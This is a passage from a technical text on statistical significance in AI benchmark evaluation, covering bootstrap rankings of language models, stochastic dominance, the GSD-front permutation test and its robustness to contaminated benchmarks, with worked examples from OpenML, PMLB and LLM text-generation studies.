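The models fall into three groups, and neighbouring models within each group do not differ significantly. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of the resamples. It leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.2 points, with an interval from 1.7 to 6.6, even though the intervals for their individual scores overlap. The comparison is paired, so the effect of a harder sample, which lowers both scores, largely cancels out. GPT-5.6-Sol, at the bottom of the middle group, leads Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro by 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.4.

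Min and colleagues also resampled the items within each benchmark. This widened the intervals slightly, and the differences between the groups remained significant. A small change is to be expected because the observed benchmark scores already contain item noise, and resampling the items adds it a second time.

These ranks describe averages, which can hide differences on particular benchmarks. On the benchmarks that test whether a model applies a fix stated in an error message, Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% of items and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 27.8%. The same panel of judges graded every benchmark, so resampling benchmarks can't reveal an error that the panel makes on all of them.

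The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few benchmarks. For the eight in the running example, its standard error is about 0.020 instead of 0.0215, and unlike the t-test, it doesn't allow for the spread being poorly estimated. Its interval is roughly −0.01 to 0.07, about a fifth narrower than the t-test's. With 107 benchmarks, the difference between the two intervals is negligible.

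### Dominance tests on items

Another group of tests compares whole distributions of scores instead of averages. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) takes its approach from finance, where investors compare uncertain returns. One system first-order dominates another if, for every threshold, it is no more likely to score at or below that threshold. Anyone who prefers higher scores would choose the dominant system. Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It requires that, for every fraction of outputs counted from the worst upward, the system's average score be at least as high as the other's. Anyone who prefers higher scores and dislikes risk would choose a system that dominates in this sense.

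For example, suppose A's responses score 4, 5 and 7 on a safety scale, each a third of the time, and B's score 2, 5 and 8. A does not first-order dominate B, because B's best response scores higher than A's. The running totals, starting from the worst response, are 4, 9 and 16 for A and 2, 7 and 15 for B, so A second-order dominates B.

Real distributions rarely satisfy such conditions everywhere, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far one system falls short. For first-order dominance, they take the squared gaps at the points where the supposedly dominant system is behind and divide their sum by the sum of all the squared gaps. The ratio is 0 if that system fully dominates and 1 if its rival does. In the example it is 0.2. To rank several models, they average each model's ratio over all its rivals, so, as with average ranks, how two models compare may depend on the others in the pool.

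They combined eight automatic metrics into one score per output and compared models on 5,000 samples from MixInstruct, a data set of instructions. Flan-T5 ranked close to last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that doesn't reflect how bad the worst outputs are. Dominance does reflect this, which is an advantage for safety work. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) keeps the metrics separate. Under its definition, one model dominates another if their outputs can be paired so that the first model's output is at least as good on every metric in every pair. The test statistic measures how far the best available pairing falls short of this, which preserves the relationship between metrics that a combined score may hide.

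Both papers treat a model's output on an item as the sampled unit. Their tests rely on central limit theorems in which the number of outputs goes to infinity, and their bootstraps resample outputs. A significant result therefore generalizes to more items of the same kind, but not to other benchmarks. Jansen and colleagues' version of generalized stochastic dominance instead treats the benchmark as the unit.

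### Independence and near-duplicates

All the methods that count benchmarks assume that the benchmarks are drawn i.i.d. from the population the claim is about. The Wilcoxon test also needs symmetric differences under the null hypothesis, and the bootstrap needs enough benchmarks to represent the population's variety. In some cases, exchangeability can replace i.i.d. sampling. De Finetti's theorem shows that if an exchangeable sequence could be extended indefinitely, its members behave like independent draws from some unknown distribution. The inference then applies to that distribution, which may be the kind of benchmarks one team writes rather than safety benchmarks in general.

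Min and colleagues wrote their requests to cover every behaviour in a catalogue, rather than drawing their benchmarks at random. Choosing benchmarks because they favour one system is worse, and Demšar calls it cheating.

Even an evaluator with no such intention may include near-duplicates. Suppose someone adds four copies of the first benchmark, on which A leads by 0.10, to the running example. The suite now has twelve benchmarks, eleven with a nonzero difference, and the negative ranks still add up to 6. The number of sign patterns rises from 128 to 2,048, but still only 14 of them are as favourable to A. The two-sided p-value therefore falls from 0.22 to 0.014, even though the copies add no information about either system.

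Near-duplicates have the same effect in a weaker form. If m benchmarks come in groups of k, and the A-minus-B differences within a group have correlation ρ, the suite is worth only

m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent benchmarks. With ρ = 1, each group counts once. With ρ = 0, every benchmark counts in full.

Lin and Lin estimate overlap from the benchmarks' descriptions. They calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair, give each benchmark a weight of one divided by its total similarity to all benchmarks, including itself, and add up the weights. Two unrelated benchmarks count as two, two exact copies as one, and a pair with similarity 0.5 as 1.33. When Lin and Lin added four copies of a benchmark to their collection, the 354 model configurations moved an average of 1.9 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.6 with these weights. The total is a sensible guard against double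 counting, but it isn't an effective sample size, because two benchmarks with similar descriptions may still give independent results. On another collection, BIG-bench, Lin and Lin found no clear link between the similarity of two benchmarks' descriptions and the correlation of their results after allowing for general ability.

The problem may affect TraceDance. Of its 107 benchmarks, 87 come from 28 families of behaviour, about three per family, but the bootstrap treated each benchmark as a separate draw. Suppose, for illustration, that all 107 came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.5. They would be equivalent to about 54 independent benchmarks, and the intervals for the differences would be 41% wider. Claude Opus 4.8 would still lead, by 0.7 to 7.7 points. The interval between the middle and bottom groups would run from −0.2 to 7.6, so the difference between them would no longer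 be significant. An evaluator can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole families, as Lin and Lin do for benchmarks that share question sources.

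## Testing dominance on several measures at once

The Wilcoxon test and the t-test need one number per benchmark. Safety evaluators often have more than one, such as a score for safety and a score for helpfulness. They could combine the scores in a weighted sum, but the result would then depend on weights that somebody has to defend. The Pareto front needs no weights but often includes every system. Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) is a compromise between the two. In their 2024 paper on the GSD-front, Jansen and colleagues used GSD to build a significance test that treats each benchmark as one draw from a population.

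### Outcomes and exchanges

Here, an outcome is the list of scores that one system gets on one benchmark, for example 0.80 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. A preference system is a set of outcomes with two orderings. The first, R₁, ranks outcome x at least as high as outcome y if x is at least as good on every measure. The second, R₂, orders exchanges by the size of the improvement, where an exchange replaces an outcome with one that R₁ ranks at least as high.

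How many exchanges R₂ can order depends on the measures. On a cardinal measure, such as the share of safe responses, differences have a meaning, so a gain of 0.10 is twice a gain of 0.05. On an ordinal measure, such as a grade of poor, fair or good, only the order has a meaning. In Jansen and colleagues' definition, going from y to x is at least as large an improvement as going from y′ to x′ if

- x − y ≥ x′ − y′ on every cardinal measure, and
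- x ≥ x′ ≥ y′ ≥ y on every ordinal measure.

With grades, one improvement can be ranked as at least as large as another only if it spans the other. Going from poor to good is at least as large an improvement as going from fair to good. Going from poor to fair can't be compared with going from fair to good, because the grades don't measure the distance between them.

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. It is compatible with the preference system if it respects both orderings, so that better outcomes get higher numbers and larger exchanges add at least as much utility as smaller ones. One system dominates another in the GSD sense if its expected utility over the population of benchmarks is at least as high under every compatible utility function:

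E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every compatible u

The dominance is strict if A's expected utility is also higher under at least one of these functions. The GSD-front consists of the systems that no rival strictly dominates.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) points out that two familiar criteria are special cases of GSD. If all measures are ordinal, GSD is ordinary first-order dominance. If the two orderings leave only one possible utility function, apart from the choice of zero and unit, GSD compares expected utilities. For example, with a single cardinal measure such as the share of safe responses, A dominates B if A's average over the population is at least as high as B's.

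Something similar happens with several cardinal measures, provided that scores can take any value between 0 and 1. Raising safety from 0.20 to 0.30 is as large a change as raising it from 0.80 to 0.90, so both must add the same utility. Only weighted sums of the scores with positive weights satisfy this everywhere. One system therefore dominates another exactly when its average is at least as high on every measure, because then no choice of weights can give it a lower weighted average score. Ordinal measures allow more utility functions. If only one measure is cardinal, a compatible utility function must be linear in that measure but need only be increasing in the others, according to Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues in *Robust Statistical Comparison of Random Variables with Locally Varying Scale of Measurement*.

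### Between the weighted sum and the Pareto front

In the invented scores for systems A, B and C on two benchmarks, C was off the Pareto front, but one extra point of helpfulness on benchmark 1 would have put it on. With that extra point, the scores of B and C are:

| System | Benchmark 1: safe | Benchmark 1: helpful | Benchmark 8: safe | Benchmark 8: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
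| C | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

If the two benchmarks are equally probable, B's result on benchmark 1 can be paired with C's on benchmark 8, and B's result on benchmark 8 with C's on benchmark 1. In the first pair, B is ahead by 0.06 on safety and 0.04 on helpfulness. In the second, C is ahead by 0.01 on safety and level on helpfulness. B's lead in the first pair is larger than C's in the second on both measures, so it counts for more under every compatible utility function. B therefore has the higher total utility whatever the relative importance of safety and helpfulness, and C drops off the GSD-front despite the extra point.

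System A stays on the Pareto front. It averages 0.80 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness, while system B averages 0.79 and 0.855. Neither dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how much someone values safety relative to helpfulness.

Jansen and colleagues give an example with three classifiers and four equally probable data sets. Each result consists of an accuracy on a cardinal scale and a computing time in one of three ordered categories.

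| Data set | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| D2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| D3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| D4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 beats C1 on every data set, so C1 is off the Pareto front. C3 is more accurate than C2 on D1 and D2 but less accurate on D3 and D4, so both stay on it. We can also pair the data sets in reverse order, matching C3's result on D1 with C2's on D4, C3's on D2 with C2's on D3, and so on. Three of the four pairs are exact ties. In the fourth, both classifiers are slow, and C3 has an accuracy of 0.99 against C2's 0.96. C3 therefore has the higher expected utility under every compatible function, and it is alone on the GSD-front. This result doesn't depend on the ordering of exchanges. Rioux and colleagues, who define dominance by whether such a matching exists, would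 reach the same result.

The GSD-front is never larger than the Pareto front. If a rival beats a system on every benchmark, each benchmark adds to the rival's lead in utility under every compatible utility function, so a system off the Pareto front is also off the GSD-front. A weighted sum goes further than GSD by ranking all systems in a single order, but a small change in the weights may change that order.

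The reverse matching treats an accuracy of 0.85 on D3 as equal to one of 0.85 on D2. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues accept this and require scores to be comparable across data sets, if necessary after some adjustment. Demšar's ranks avoid this requirement, but they make the comparison of two systems depend on which others are in the pool. GSD avoids that dependence, but comparability is a demanding requirement for safety benchmarks. The scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared disagreed widely about the same responses, so a safety score of 0.90 may mean very different things on two benchmarks. An evaluator could rescale the scores before comparing them, but the choice of scale would then affect the result, much as the choice of weights affects a weighted sum.

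### A statistic from a linear program

An evaluator has a sample of benchmarks and not the whole population, so dominance in the suite may be due to luck. Jansen and colleagues test whether a candidate system is on the GSD-front of a group. Their null hypothesis is that it isn't, which means that at least one rival dominates it. (They assume that no two systems are exactly equivalent.) The test splits this into one null hypothesis per rival, "this rival dominates the candidate", and uses the statistic

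d = the lowest value, over all compatible u, of (rival's average utility − candidate's average utility)

d is an infimum, a lower limit that the values may approach without reaching. If the rival dominates the candidate in the suite, no compatible utility function ranks the rival below the candidate, so d is zero or more. If d is negative, at least one compatible function ranks the candidate higher. A value far below zero is evidence against the null hypothesis.

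A linear program can find the lowest value without trying every utility function. The unknowns are the utilities of the outcomes that occur in the data, plus the worst possible outcome, set to 0, and the best possible, set to 1. With 80 benchmarks and two systems, there are at most 162 values. Each relation in R₁ or R₂ is a linear inequality between some of them. The quantity to minimize is also linear, because it is a sum in which each utility is multiplied by the share of the rival's results with that outcome minus the candidate's share. The difficulty is the number of inequalities, since R₂ compares pairs of outcomes with other pairs. The work may therefore grow with the fourth power of the number of benchmarks, so doubling the suite could multiply it by sixteen.

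Only the outcomes in the data constrain the utilities, so the utilities can vary somewhat more freely than in the population version. Within a small suite, a system might therefore have the higher average on every measure and still not dominate.

To find out how low d could fall by chance, Jansen and colleagues use a permutation test. With s benchmarks, it works as follows:

1. Put the rival's s outcomes and the candidate's s outcomes into one pool of 2s.
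2. Split the pool at random into two groups of s, and label one group "rival" and the other "candidate".
3. Solve the linear program again for this split.
4. Repeat this many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the d from the real data is lower than nearly all the others, all but 5% of them at the 0.05 level.

The random splits represent the case in which rejection is hardest to justify, that of two systems whose outcomes have the same distribution.

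If the rival dominates the candidate in the suite, the real d is zero or higher and the test can't reject. Every split has a mirror image with the two labels exchanged. A utility function that puts the "rival" group ahead in one puts it behind in the other, so at least one of the two values of d is zero or lower. At least half of all splits therefore have a d no higher than the real one, and the p-value is at least 0.5.

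### The static and the dynamic test

With six rivals there are six p-values, and Jansen and colleagues offer two ways to combine them.

The static test runs every pairwise test between the candidate and its rivals at the full level α, usually 0.05, and declares the candidate to be on the front only if all of them reject. Unlike the tests of all pairs that Demšar recommends, this needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If some rival really does dominate the candidate, a false declaration requires rejecting the null hypothesis for that rival, which happens with probability at most α. Requiring the other five rejections as well can only lower the probability of a false declaration. The drawback is that the test cannot declare the candidate to be on the front if even one pairwise test fails to reject.

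The dynamic test uses the data to choose the group. It runs each pairwise test at α divided by the number of rivals, which is about 0.0083 for six rivals and a level of 0.05. It then declares the candidate to be on the front of the group made up of itself and the rivals whose null hypotheses it rejected. This declaration is false if any rejection is false. Each of the six tests has a probability of at most α/6 of producing a false rejection, so the probability of at least one is at most α. This limit holds even if the tests are correlated, as they will be when they share a candidate.

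Jansen and colleagues also prove that both tests are consistent. If the candidate really is on the front, the probability of detecting it approaches 1 as the number of benchmarks grows, under a technical condition that both of their applications meet. All these guarantees assume that each pairwise test keeps its false positive rate at or below its significance level.

### Results on OpenML and PMLB

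The larger of the two experiments used results from OpenML, a website where people share data sets and the results of machine-learning methods on them. Jansen and colleagues selected 80 data sets with two classes each and compared seven classifiers by accuracy, training time and prediction time. Computing times depend heavily on the machine, so they sorted the times into ten categories and treated them as ordinal.

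Random forests, k-nearest neighbours and decision trees were on the GSD-front in the suite itself. Decision trees dominated the other four classifiers, including the support vector machine (SVM). Jansen and colleagues then tested the SVM as the candidate against the other six classifiers.

| Rival | Observed d | Rejected at 0.05/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (xGBoost) | −0.438 | yes |
| Random forest | −0.419 | yes |
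| k-nearest neighbours | −0.388 | yes |
| Elastic net | −0.338 | yes |
| Logistic regression | −0.049 | no |
| Decision tree | 0.013 | no |

The value for xGBoost means that under some compatible utility function scaled from 0 to 1, its average utility was about 0.44 lower than the SVM's. The dynamic test puts the SVM on the front when it is compared with the first four rivals in the table. The decision tree keeps the static test from rejecting its null hypothesis.

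Counts across the 80 data sets help explain the decision tree's position. The tree beat the SVM on all three measures on 27 data sets, and on 9 more it was at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On 41 data sets the SVM was more accurate but slower in training or prediction, and on the remaining 3 the tree was more accurate but slower in one of the two. The SVM never beat the tree on all three measures. A Pareto analysis finds no winner, because on 44 data sets each classifier was better than the other on at least one measure. GSD also takes into account that the tree was more accurate on average, 0.831 against 0.811, and usually faster.

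Other methods separated the classifiers less well. Jansen and colleagues applied Demšar's tests to each measure separately, and no classifier was significantly worse than another on all three. A first-order dominance test, which treats accuracy as ordinal like the other two measures, found no significant differences at the 0.05 level. So some of GSD's power in this experiment comes from treating the size of differences in accuracy as meaningful.

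The results are weaker evidence of how the methods perform at their best, because OpenML's users choose the settings of the classifiers they upload, and some methods depend more than others on careful tuning. Jansen and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why decision trees did surprisingly well. The results may also depend on the choice of time categories. Each category contains a tenth of the recorded times, so if the cut-offs come from all seven classifiers together, adding an eighth would shift them and could change the comparison between two of the original seven.

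In the other experiment, Jansen and colleagues tuned all the methods in the same way. They tested compressed rule ensembles, a recently proposed method, against five established methods on 62 data sets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks (PMLB). They measured ordinary accuracy, accuracy after random changes to 20% of the inputs, and accuracy after random changes to 20% of the labels, and treated the last two measures as ordinal.

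None of the five tests rejected its null hypothesis, even at the uncorrected level of 0.05. Random forests dominated the new method within the suite, with a d of 0.024 and an average accuracy of 0.863 against 0.781, so that test could not have rejected. Against the other four rivals, d lay between −0.056 and −0.103, which chance could explain. The data show neither that the new method belongs on the front of any group of these rivals nor that it is dominated.

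### Reshuffling paired results

In both experiments all classifiers ran on the same data sets, but step 1 of the test pools the 2s outcomes and discards the information about which two belong to the same data set. The procedure comes from *Robust Statistical Comparison*, which was written for two separate samples. One of its applications compares 100 men with 100 women on income, health and education. No man is paired with a particular woman, so pooling is natural. The resulting test is exact if all observations are independent draws from one distribution, a standard result that *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) starts from.

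Two systems' scores on the same benchmark are seldom independent, because a hard benchmark usually lowers both. The alternative to reshuffling the pooled scores is to keep each pair together and randomly swap the labels "A" and "B" within each benchmark. For tests of averages, *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) likewise describes swapping within pairs for matched data and reshuffling the pool for unmatched data.

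The difference can be large. Suppose that the eight safety benchmarks of the running example have these scores, which keep A's lead of 0.03:

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

For simplicity, the statistic here is the difference between the averages. Swapping labels within benchmarks gives a one-sided p-value of 15/128, or 0.12, close to the results of the t-test and the Wilcoxon test. Reshuffling the pool gives about 0.4. If A had been ahead by exactly 0.03 on every benchmark, only one of the 256 patterns of swaps would be as favourable to A as the original labels, so the paired p-value would be 0.004. The pooled p-value would still be about 0.4, because a lead of 0.03 is small compared with the range of difficulty, from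 0.30 to 0.95.

A short calculation shows when pooling is too cautious and when it is not cautious enough. Let V be the variance of a system's scores across benchmarks, the same for both systems, and let ρ be the correlation between the two systems' scores. If the systems are equally good, then in large samples

actual variance of the difference in averages = 2V(1 − ρ)/s

variance under pooled reshuffling = 2V/s

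In the table, ρ is about 0.96, which makes the pooled standard error almost five times too large. With a positive correlation, the test stays within its nominal false positive rate but misses real differences. With a negative correlation, it rejects the null hypothesis too often. At ρ = −0.5, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would have an actual false positive rate of about 9%. Safety suites could produce negative correlations, because a system that refuses readily does well on benchmarks of harmful requests and badly on benchmarks of needless refusal, while a more compliant system does the opposite.

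Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, who applied GSD to classifiers before the 2024 paper, describe their test in two inconsistent ways. In the text, they randomly swap the roles of the two classifiers "for every data set in the sample", which is the paired scheme. In the numbered steps, they pool all 2s outcomes and consider every way to split them in half. With five benchmarks, the paired scheme has 32 patterns of swaps and a lowest possible p-value of 0.031, while the pooled scheme has 252 ways to halve the ten outcomes and a lowest possible p-value of 0.004.

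They also tested the method on simulated classifiers, with between 7 and 18 data sets, and found that it recovered the true dominance relations at least as well as a strict version of Demšar's approach. But they drew each classifier's scores independently and made all data sets equally difficult. They justified this by proving that shared differences in difficulty leave the dominance relation unchanged. Those differences still affect the test, because they create correlation that pooled reshuffling wrongly counts as noise. A simulation without them can't show the resulting loss of power.

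*Bootstrapping and permuting paired t-test type statistics* (Konietschke and Pauly, 2013) proves that permutation schemes which pool matched data and ignore the pairing are valid in large samples for statistics of the t-test kind. These statistics divide the difference by its estimated standard error. That standard error reflects the correlation within pairs, so the division largely corrects for ignoring the pairing. The GSD statistic has no such division, so the result does not carry over to it.

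Swapping within benchmarks is exact if exchanging A and B leaves the joint probabilities of their scores unchanged. This condition is slightly stronger than their scores having the same distribution, but the difference may not matter much in large samples. *Marginal homogeneity tests with panel data* (2024) examines permutation tests for units observed in several periods and finds that with two periods they are valid in large samples even without dividing by a standard error. Two systems on each benchmark correspond to two periods, although the GSD statistic would need its own proof.

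Pooling probably reduces the test's power on OpenML. Classifiers tend to do well on the same data sets and to be slow on the same large ones, so their results are probably positively correlated. If so, the four rejections would still hold, but the pooling might partly explain the failure to reject against logistic regression and four of the five failures on PMLB. An evaluator using the test on a suite of AI benchmarks can change step 2 to swap results within each benchmark and leave the linear program unchanged.

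### "Not dominated" is weaker than "dominates"

A rejection shows that a rival does not dominate the candidate. For the SVM and xGBoost, this means at least one compatible utility function favours the SVM, though others, perhaps most, may favour xGBoost.

The weakness matters in safety comparisons because a system can easily be undominated. One system can dominate another only if its average is at least as high on every cardinal measure. A system that refuses every request is useless but has a perfect safety score, so no system with a lower safety average can dominate it. It would be on the GSD-front alongside systems that are nearly as safe and far more helpful. Being on the front is therefore a minimum requirement. Jansen and colleagues present it as a check on whether a new method might improve on existing ones or "disqualifies itself from the outset".

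Writers can easily claim more than a rejection supports. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025) applied the test to language models, sampling prompts instead of benchmarks. They compared human continuations of a text with those of a language model under five methods of choosing the next word, using one automatic quality score and two human ratings. They conclude that human writing improves quality, or at least doesn't lower it. But a rejection shows only that, for each of the five methods, some compatible utility function ranks the human text higher. Others may rank the machine's text higher.

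Ideally, the null hypothesis would be "A does not dominate B", so that rejecting it would establish dominance. *Robust Statistical Comparison* calls this the ideal pair of hypotheses but explains why its test uses another. A permutation test needs a least favourable case from which to calculate the p-value. If the null hypothesis is that B dominates A, that case is two identical distributions. If the null hypothesis is that A does not dominate B, no single case is least favourable, because A can fail to dominate in countless ways. One utility function might favour B by a tiny amount while all the others favour A, and no finite suite could rule that out. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues add that a consistent test of this kind seems unattainable for ordinary first-order dominance.

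As a partial remedy, *Robust Statistical Comparison* suggests running the test again with A and B swapped. If the data reject "B dominates A" but not "A dominates B", the pattern fits dominance by A but doesn't prove it, since the second test may have failed to reject only because the suite was small. The comparison of men and women has the same limitation. The question was whether women are poorer than men under every compatible way of combining income, health and education. The test rejected the hypothesis that women are at least as well off under every such way, at a level of about 0.05, but only with the stronger settings of an option that excludes utility functions that barely distinguish better outcomes from worse ones. The option makes the test more sensitive to dominance, and Jansen and colleagues left it out of the 2024 experiments because they were looking for incomparability.

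If all measures are cardinal, an evaluator can test dominance more directly. A then dominates B when its average is at least as high on every measure, so the evaluator can run a separate paired test on each measure at level α. If A is significantly better on all of them, the evaluator concludes that A dominates B, and the error rate stays at or below α for the same reason as in the static test. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues compare their own test with this rule, which they describe as very conservative. In the running example, A would fail regardless of its helpfulness results, because its lead in safety has a one-sided p-value of about 0.10.

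## The view that part of the suite may be unrepresentative

An evaluator can treat most of the suite as a fair sample and allow for a limited number of unrepresentative benchmarks, without knowing which ones they are. This is a middle position between assuming i.i.d. sampling for every benchmark, which few evaluators could defend, and confining the claim to the suite, which leaves out what most readers care about, namely how the systems compare beyond it.

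Survey researchers also work with samples that may be unrepresentative. Jansen and colleagues, in *Robust Statistical Comparison*, note that people's chance of being included in a survey often depends on whether it runs by phone, online or in person, and sometimes on what it measures. Researchers try to correct for this by giving some answers more weight or by sending interviewers along random routes, but random routes can introduce other biases. Evaluators of AI systems have fewer options because there is no register of possible benchmarks from which to calculate weights.

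Evaluators can drop a benchmark they doubt, but doing so can change the result of the comparison. In the running example, dropping the last benchmark, on which B leads by 0.08, raises A's average lead from 0.03 to 0.046 and lowers the two-sided p-value of the t-test from 0.21 to 0.04. There may be a good reason to drop it, but an evaluator who looks for faults only in the benchmarks on which a favoured system does badly will probably find some. Setting a limit on the number of bad benchmarks, without naming them, removes the temptation to search selectively.

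Such an analysis produces what *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* calls the contamination tolerance, the highest share of contamination at which a robust test still rejects the null hypothesis. Readers who believe the true share is lower can accept the rejection without knowing the exact share. A's lead of 0.03 has no contamination tolerance because the test doesn't reject even if the sample is perfect.

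### Discounting some of the wins

The sign test, which only counts wins, gives the simplest example. If A and B were equally good, A would beat B on all eight benchmarks with probability 1/2⁸, or 0.004. Now suppose that k of the eight come from some other source, on which A always wins. The remaining 8 − k are fair draws, and A wins all of them by luck with probability 1/2⁸⁻ᵏ. That is 0.008 for one suspect benchmark, 0.016 for two, 0.031 for three and 0.063 for four, so A's eight wins remain significant at the 0.05 level with up to three suspect benchmarks.

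This calculation assumes that the suspect benchmarks entered the suite regardless of how A did on the others. Suppose instead that someone ran A and B on eight fair benchmarks and then replaced up to k of A's losses with wins. A would finish with eight wins whenever it had originally won at least 8 − k. This has probability 9/256, or 0.035, for one replacement and 37/256, or 0.145, for two, so the tolerance falls from three to one. *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption* (Schrab and Kim, 2025) presents permutation tests that keep their false positive rate even when an adversary may have tampered with the data.

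A bad benchmark can add only one win to a sign test. It can distort the result more under generalized stochastic dominance, which also uses the size of differences, so the evaluator needs a way to describe everything that benchmark might have contained.

### Credal sets and the contamination model

Isaac Levi introduced credal sets, which are sets of candidate probability distributions, in 1974 for cases where no single distribution can be justified. Peter Walley built a theory of inference on them in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025) object to spreading belief evenly over the candidates, as a Bayesian might prefer, because an even spread expresses indifference between them, which is a definite opinion, not ignorance.

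The contamination model is a particular credal set. It comes from robust statistics, the study of methods that still work when their assumptions are slightly wrong, and above all from the work of Peter Huber. It starts from a central distribution P and a share ε, and contains every mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where Q can be any distribution at all. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that these are exactly the distributions that give every event at least 1 − ε times its probability under P. If P gives an event a probability of 0.5 and ε is 0.1, every member of the set gives it between 0.45 and 0.55.

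Jansen and colleagues put the observed suite at the centre and use the degree of contamination, g = k/s, as the share. To find the worst case for an average, one gives the whole share g to the worst possible outcome. With one suspect benchmark among the eight, A's average lead over B could be as low as

(7/8) × 0.03 − 1/8 = −0.099

and by the same reasoning as high as 0.151. At the lower end, an eighth of the weight belongs to benchmarks on which B is always safe and A never is.

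### How the threshold arises

The ordinary test rejects the hypothesis that a rival dominates the candidate if d, the rival's lowest possible lead in average utility, is far below its reshuffled values. Contamination could cause a false rejection by making the observed d too low or the reshuffled values too high. The robust test allows for both.

For the observed value, the most cautious assumption is that a share g of the rival's results should have had the best possible outcome, with a utility of 1, and a share g of the candidate's the worst, with a utility of 0. Under every utility function, the difference between the averages shrinks by the factor 1 − g and then rises by g. The observed statistic could therefore be as high as

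(1 − g)d + g

For a reshuffled value d*, the most cautious assumption is the opposite one, which gives

(1 − g)d* − g

A reshuffle counts towards rejection only if its lowest possible value is still above the highest possible observed value. Rearranging that inequality gives

d* − d > 2g/(1 − g) = 2k/(s − k)

The evaluator doesn't have to solve any further linear programs, because the robust test uses the values of d from the ordinary test and only demands a larger gap. The p-value becomes a function of k:

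p(k) = 1 − (share of reshuffles with d* − d > 2k/(s − k))

Jansen and colleagues derive this in the supplement to *Robust Statistical Comparison*. When k is 0, p is the ordinary p-value. As k grows, fewer reshuffles clear the threshold, so p rises.

A case small enough to work out exactly shows how fast it rises. Suppose the candidate scores 0.9 for safety on each of ten benchmarks, the rival scores 0.1 on each, and utility equals the score. Then d is −0.8, and there are 184,756 ways to split the twenty results into two groups of ten.

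| Suspect benchmarks | Required gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 | 0.000005 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.222 | 0.0005 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.500 | 0.09 |
| 3 of 10 | 0.857 | 0.67 |

Even this enormous and perfectly consistent lead tolerates only one suspect benchmark at the 0.05 level.

There is also a general ceiling. As in the ordinary test, at least half of all splits have a d* of zero or lower, so a test at any usual level can reject only if d itself is below −2k/(s − k). Since d is never below −1, no data can produce a rejection once a third of the suite is under suspicion. For a given d, writing |d| for its size, the number of suspect benchmarks must satisfy

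k < s|d| / (2 + |d|)

In the running example, a single suspect benchmark among eight requires a gap of 0.286, more than nine times A's lead.

### Seven data sets out of 80

In the comparison of seven classifiers on 80 OpenML data sets, the dynamic test placed the support vector machine (SVM) on the front of a group made up of the SVM and four rivals. Jansen and colleagues then raised k until each of the four rejections no longer held at the corrected level of 0.05/6. They describe the resulting tolerances as approximate.

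| Rival | Observed d | Highest k that d allows | Reported tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | −0.338 | 11 | 7 |
| k-nearest neighbours | −0.388 | 12 | 8 |
| Random forest | −0.419 | 13 | 11 |
| Gradient boosting (xGBoost) | −0.438 | 14 | 11 |

The third column comes from the ceiling formula. The reported tolerances are lower because the spread of the reshuffled values below zero takes up part of the gap. The conclusion about the whole group requires all four rejections, so it holds with up to 7 contaminated data sets, or almost 9% of the suite. At 7, the required gap is 14/73, or 0.19.

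That is a good result for this method. In *Robust Statistical Comparison*, the comparison of men and women was no longer statistically significant once a little more than 1% of the data, two people out of 200, could be arbitrary. Jansen and colleagues conclude that ignoring even very slight contamination can seriously inflate the false positive rate.

### One prompt out of 50

The comparison of human and machine-written text by Garces Arias and colleagues is closer to the evaluation of AI systems. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a decoding strategy picks one. The researchers took 50 prompts from two collections, WikiText and WikiNews, and had an open model, Qwen 2.5-7B, continue each prompt under five strategies:

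- beam search, which keeps track of several probable continuations at once
- contrastive search, which also penalizes repetition
- temperature sampling, which draws words at random after sharpening or flattening the probabilities
- top-k sampling, which draws only from a fixed number of the most probable words
- nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest group of words that together reach a set probability

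With the human continuation of each prompt, this made 300 texts. Each text got three scores. One was Q\*Text, an automatic measure that combines how predictable, varied and coherent a text is. The other two were ratings from 1 to 5 by two team members who did not know where the text came from. The researchers treated Q\*Text as cardinal and the ratings as ordinal.

All five pairwise tests rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level, but four of the rejections hold only if at most one prompt is contaminated, and the fifth holds with up to three. The overall conclusion depends on all five, so it holds with at most one contaminated prompt, or 2% of the sample of 50. A comparison must clear the ordinary test by 2/49, or 0.041, to allow for one contaminated prompt, and by 0.083 to allow for two, so the four weaker comparisons must have cleared it by a margin between those figures.

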